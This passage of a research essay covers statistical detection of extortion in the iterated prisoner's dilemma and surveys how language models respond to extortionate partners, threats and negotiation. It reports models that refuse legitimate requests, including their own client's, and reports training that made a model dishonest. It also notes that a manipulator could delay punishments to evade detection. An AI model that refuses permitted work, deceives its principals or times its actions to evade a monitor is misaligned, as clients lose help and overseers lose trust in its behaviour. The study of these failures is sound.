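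### Detecting extortion from the record of play

For the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a statistical method can detect extortion from what a player did, without access to its strategy. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2019), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, start by counting how often a player cooperated after each possible outcome of the previous round. Call these frequencies f₁ after mutual cooperation, f₂ after only this player cooperated, f₃ after only the other did, and f₄ after mutual defection. With the usual payoffs, every exact extortion strategy satisfies

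f₁ = (1 + 2(f₂ + f₃))/3, f₂ + f₃ < 1, and f₄ = 0.

Press and Dyson's strategy with χ = 3 meets all three conditions. Observed frequencies rarely fit exactly, so the method finds the closest fixed relationship between the two players' surpluses and adds up the squared errors. A small total and a fitted χ above 1 suggest extortion.

Knight and his colleagues show why the strict definition isn't enough. A strategy called Extort-2, which has χ = 2, played 20 rounds against a player that alternated between cooperating and defecting. Its observed frequencies were 1, 1/5, 3/8 and 0, which break the first condition. But the calculated squared errors total only 0.04 and the fitted χ is 1.94, so the method would correctly flag the strategy as suspicious. In the published version, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024) also checked the method on long matches, where strategies with a true χ of 2, 3 and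 10 had fitted values of 1.998, 3.002 and 10.007.

The method works less well if the victim gives in completely. Against someone who always cooperates, two of the four situations never arise, so Knight and colleagues fill in the missing frequencies with the player's overall rate of cooperation. When Extort-2 plays such a victim, it still takes twice the victim's surplus, but by calculation the squared errors rise to about 0.58 and the fitted χ falls to about 1.2. The most successful extortion is therefore among the hardest to detect. The researchers suggest measuring strategies in a noisy environment, where the missing situations would sometimes arise.

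Extortion aimed only at weak players can also escape notice. In a tournament of 204 strategies, Extort-2 outscored its opponent in 85% of its matches but finished 200th by average score. The highest scorers, which researchers had trained to maximise their score, cooperated with one another and extorted some of the weaker strategies. Their squared errors, averaged over all opponents, were mostly between 0.7 and 1.1, compared with 0.02 for Extort-2, so the average hides their extortion. A developer using this method to check whether a trained agent has learned to extort should test it separately against each kind of opponent, including very compliant ones.

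Implicit extortion is even harder to detect outside such games, because someone has to know the payoffs and classify every action as cooperation or defection. In Christiano's smear campaign example, the target doesn't know that another player is responding to it. The method also considers only the previous round, so a manipulator could avoid detection by delaying its punishments.

A positive result also doesn't settle whether refusing is wise. A player earns more by always cooperating with Press and Dyson's extortioner than by always defecting against it. If the extortioner never changes, a reputation for giving in is worth having, so the arrangement is a trade by Christiano's criterion. But if the extortioner would offer fair terms to a player known to refuse, that player could earn even more, and the same behaviour is a threat.

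### Language models facing extortionate and generous partners

Some language models hardly distinguish between extortionate and generous partners. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five small open models play the iterated prisoner's dilemma against the four programs from the 2014 experiment with human volunteers. Three were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and two were ordinary instruction-tuned models. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each program and knew the number of rounds in advance.

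The first column of figures shows how much more often each model cooperated with generous programs than with extortionate ones. The second shows how much less often it cooperated after its partner had exploited it than after mutual cooperation. Both are in percentage points.

| Model | Generous minus extortionate | Drop after exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 53 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 33 | 47 |
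| Olmo-3-7B-Think (reasoning) | 2 | 9 |
| gemma-3-12b-it | 7 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −12 | −28 |
| Qwen3-8B with a reminder about the total score | 80 | 91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same reminder | −10 | −18 |

The people Hilbe and colleagues tested cooperated about 34 points more with the generous programs than with the extortionate ones, almost the same difference as for the DeepSeek model. Llama cooperated more with the extortionate programs and became more cooperative after being exploited, which makes it easy to exploit.

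The reminder was that maximising each round's payoff might not produce the highest total. It increased Qwen's difference from 53 to 80 points, mainly because Qwen kept cooperating with generous partners, but it hardly affected Llama.

Qwen's reasoning suggests that it defected to earn more in the current round, even though its behaviour looks like resistance to extortion. In one early round, it let p be the chance that its partner would cooperate, calculated that cooperating would earn 3p and defecting 4p + 1, and defected. It didn't consider how its choice would affect later rounds. In the threat game, the same reasoning would lead it to pay. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that refuses to cooperate with an extortioner would also refuse a threat.

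In preliminary tests by Oesterheld and colleagues using scenarios with explicit threats, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. A pointless threat is one the target has no reason to care about, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas unless the target ends its campaign. The researchers suspect the models gave in because, when someone in the training text makes a strange threat, the target usually does have a reason to care. Neither these models nor the ones that hardly ever gave in were weighing what the other side had threatened to do. Pointless threats would be easy to add to any evaluation of newer models.

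### Bargaining without giving in or refusing everything

Negotiation tests show how much an agent can lose by being too firm. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) presents 1,764 scenarios in which an agent negotiates refunds, bills or sales for a person. The other side follows fixed rules and uses tactics such as false deadlines and bluffed final offers. To succeed, the agent has to reach an acceptable deal if there is one, walk away if there isn't, and avoid exceeding its authority or revealing private information.

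A simple program that never made concessions succeeded in only 13% of scenarios, mostly ones where no acceptable deal existed, and the other side walked away from it in 97%. A program that accepted the first offer agreed to terms worse than its client's limit in 99%. A more careful program succeeded in 92%, so neither extreme was necessary. The 17 open-weight language models that Liu tested had success rates from 6% to 75%.

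Understanding the other side doesn't guarantee a better deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told language models what their negotiating partners wanted. The models used this information accurately in their reasoning but didn't reliably get better deals. Opening offers largely determined the results. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that some models revealed their limits early in price negotiations, while people usually settled near the middle of the possible range. Correctly labelling a demand as a threat or a trade is therefore a separate skill from responding well to it, and developers should test both.

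Training an agent to be firm can make it unhelpful to the person it represents. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models that had to protect a client's interests while another party pressed them for information and concessions. Nine failed in fewer than a fifth of trials. Three failed in 54% to 75% of trials, mostly because they refused legitimate requests, including the client's own. These three refused even more when instructed to treat the other party as an adversarial stranger.

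In Li and Shi's experiments, prompting and further training reduced leaks but increased unnecessary refusals, or did the reverse. They conclude that this trade-off is a structural limit. That conclusion seems too strong, because their training experiments used small models and a few dozen test items. One of their own results also counts against it. On 12 items designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, labelling each message with who the agent was addressing reduced the refusals from 9 to 3 without making leaks more likely.

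Li and Shi also quote Anthropic's account of a similar trade-off in two of its earlier models. Claude Opus 4.7's training had included business skills and robustness against adversarial agents, and Anthropic found that this had contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic removed that training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Co-training against threat-makers could also make an agent less honest, so a developer should check for that as well as for less willingness to trade.
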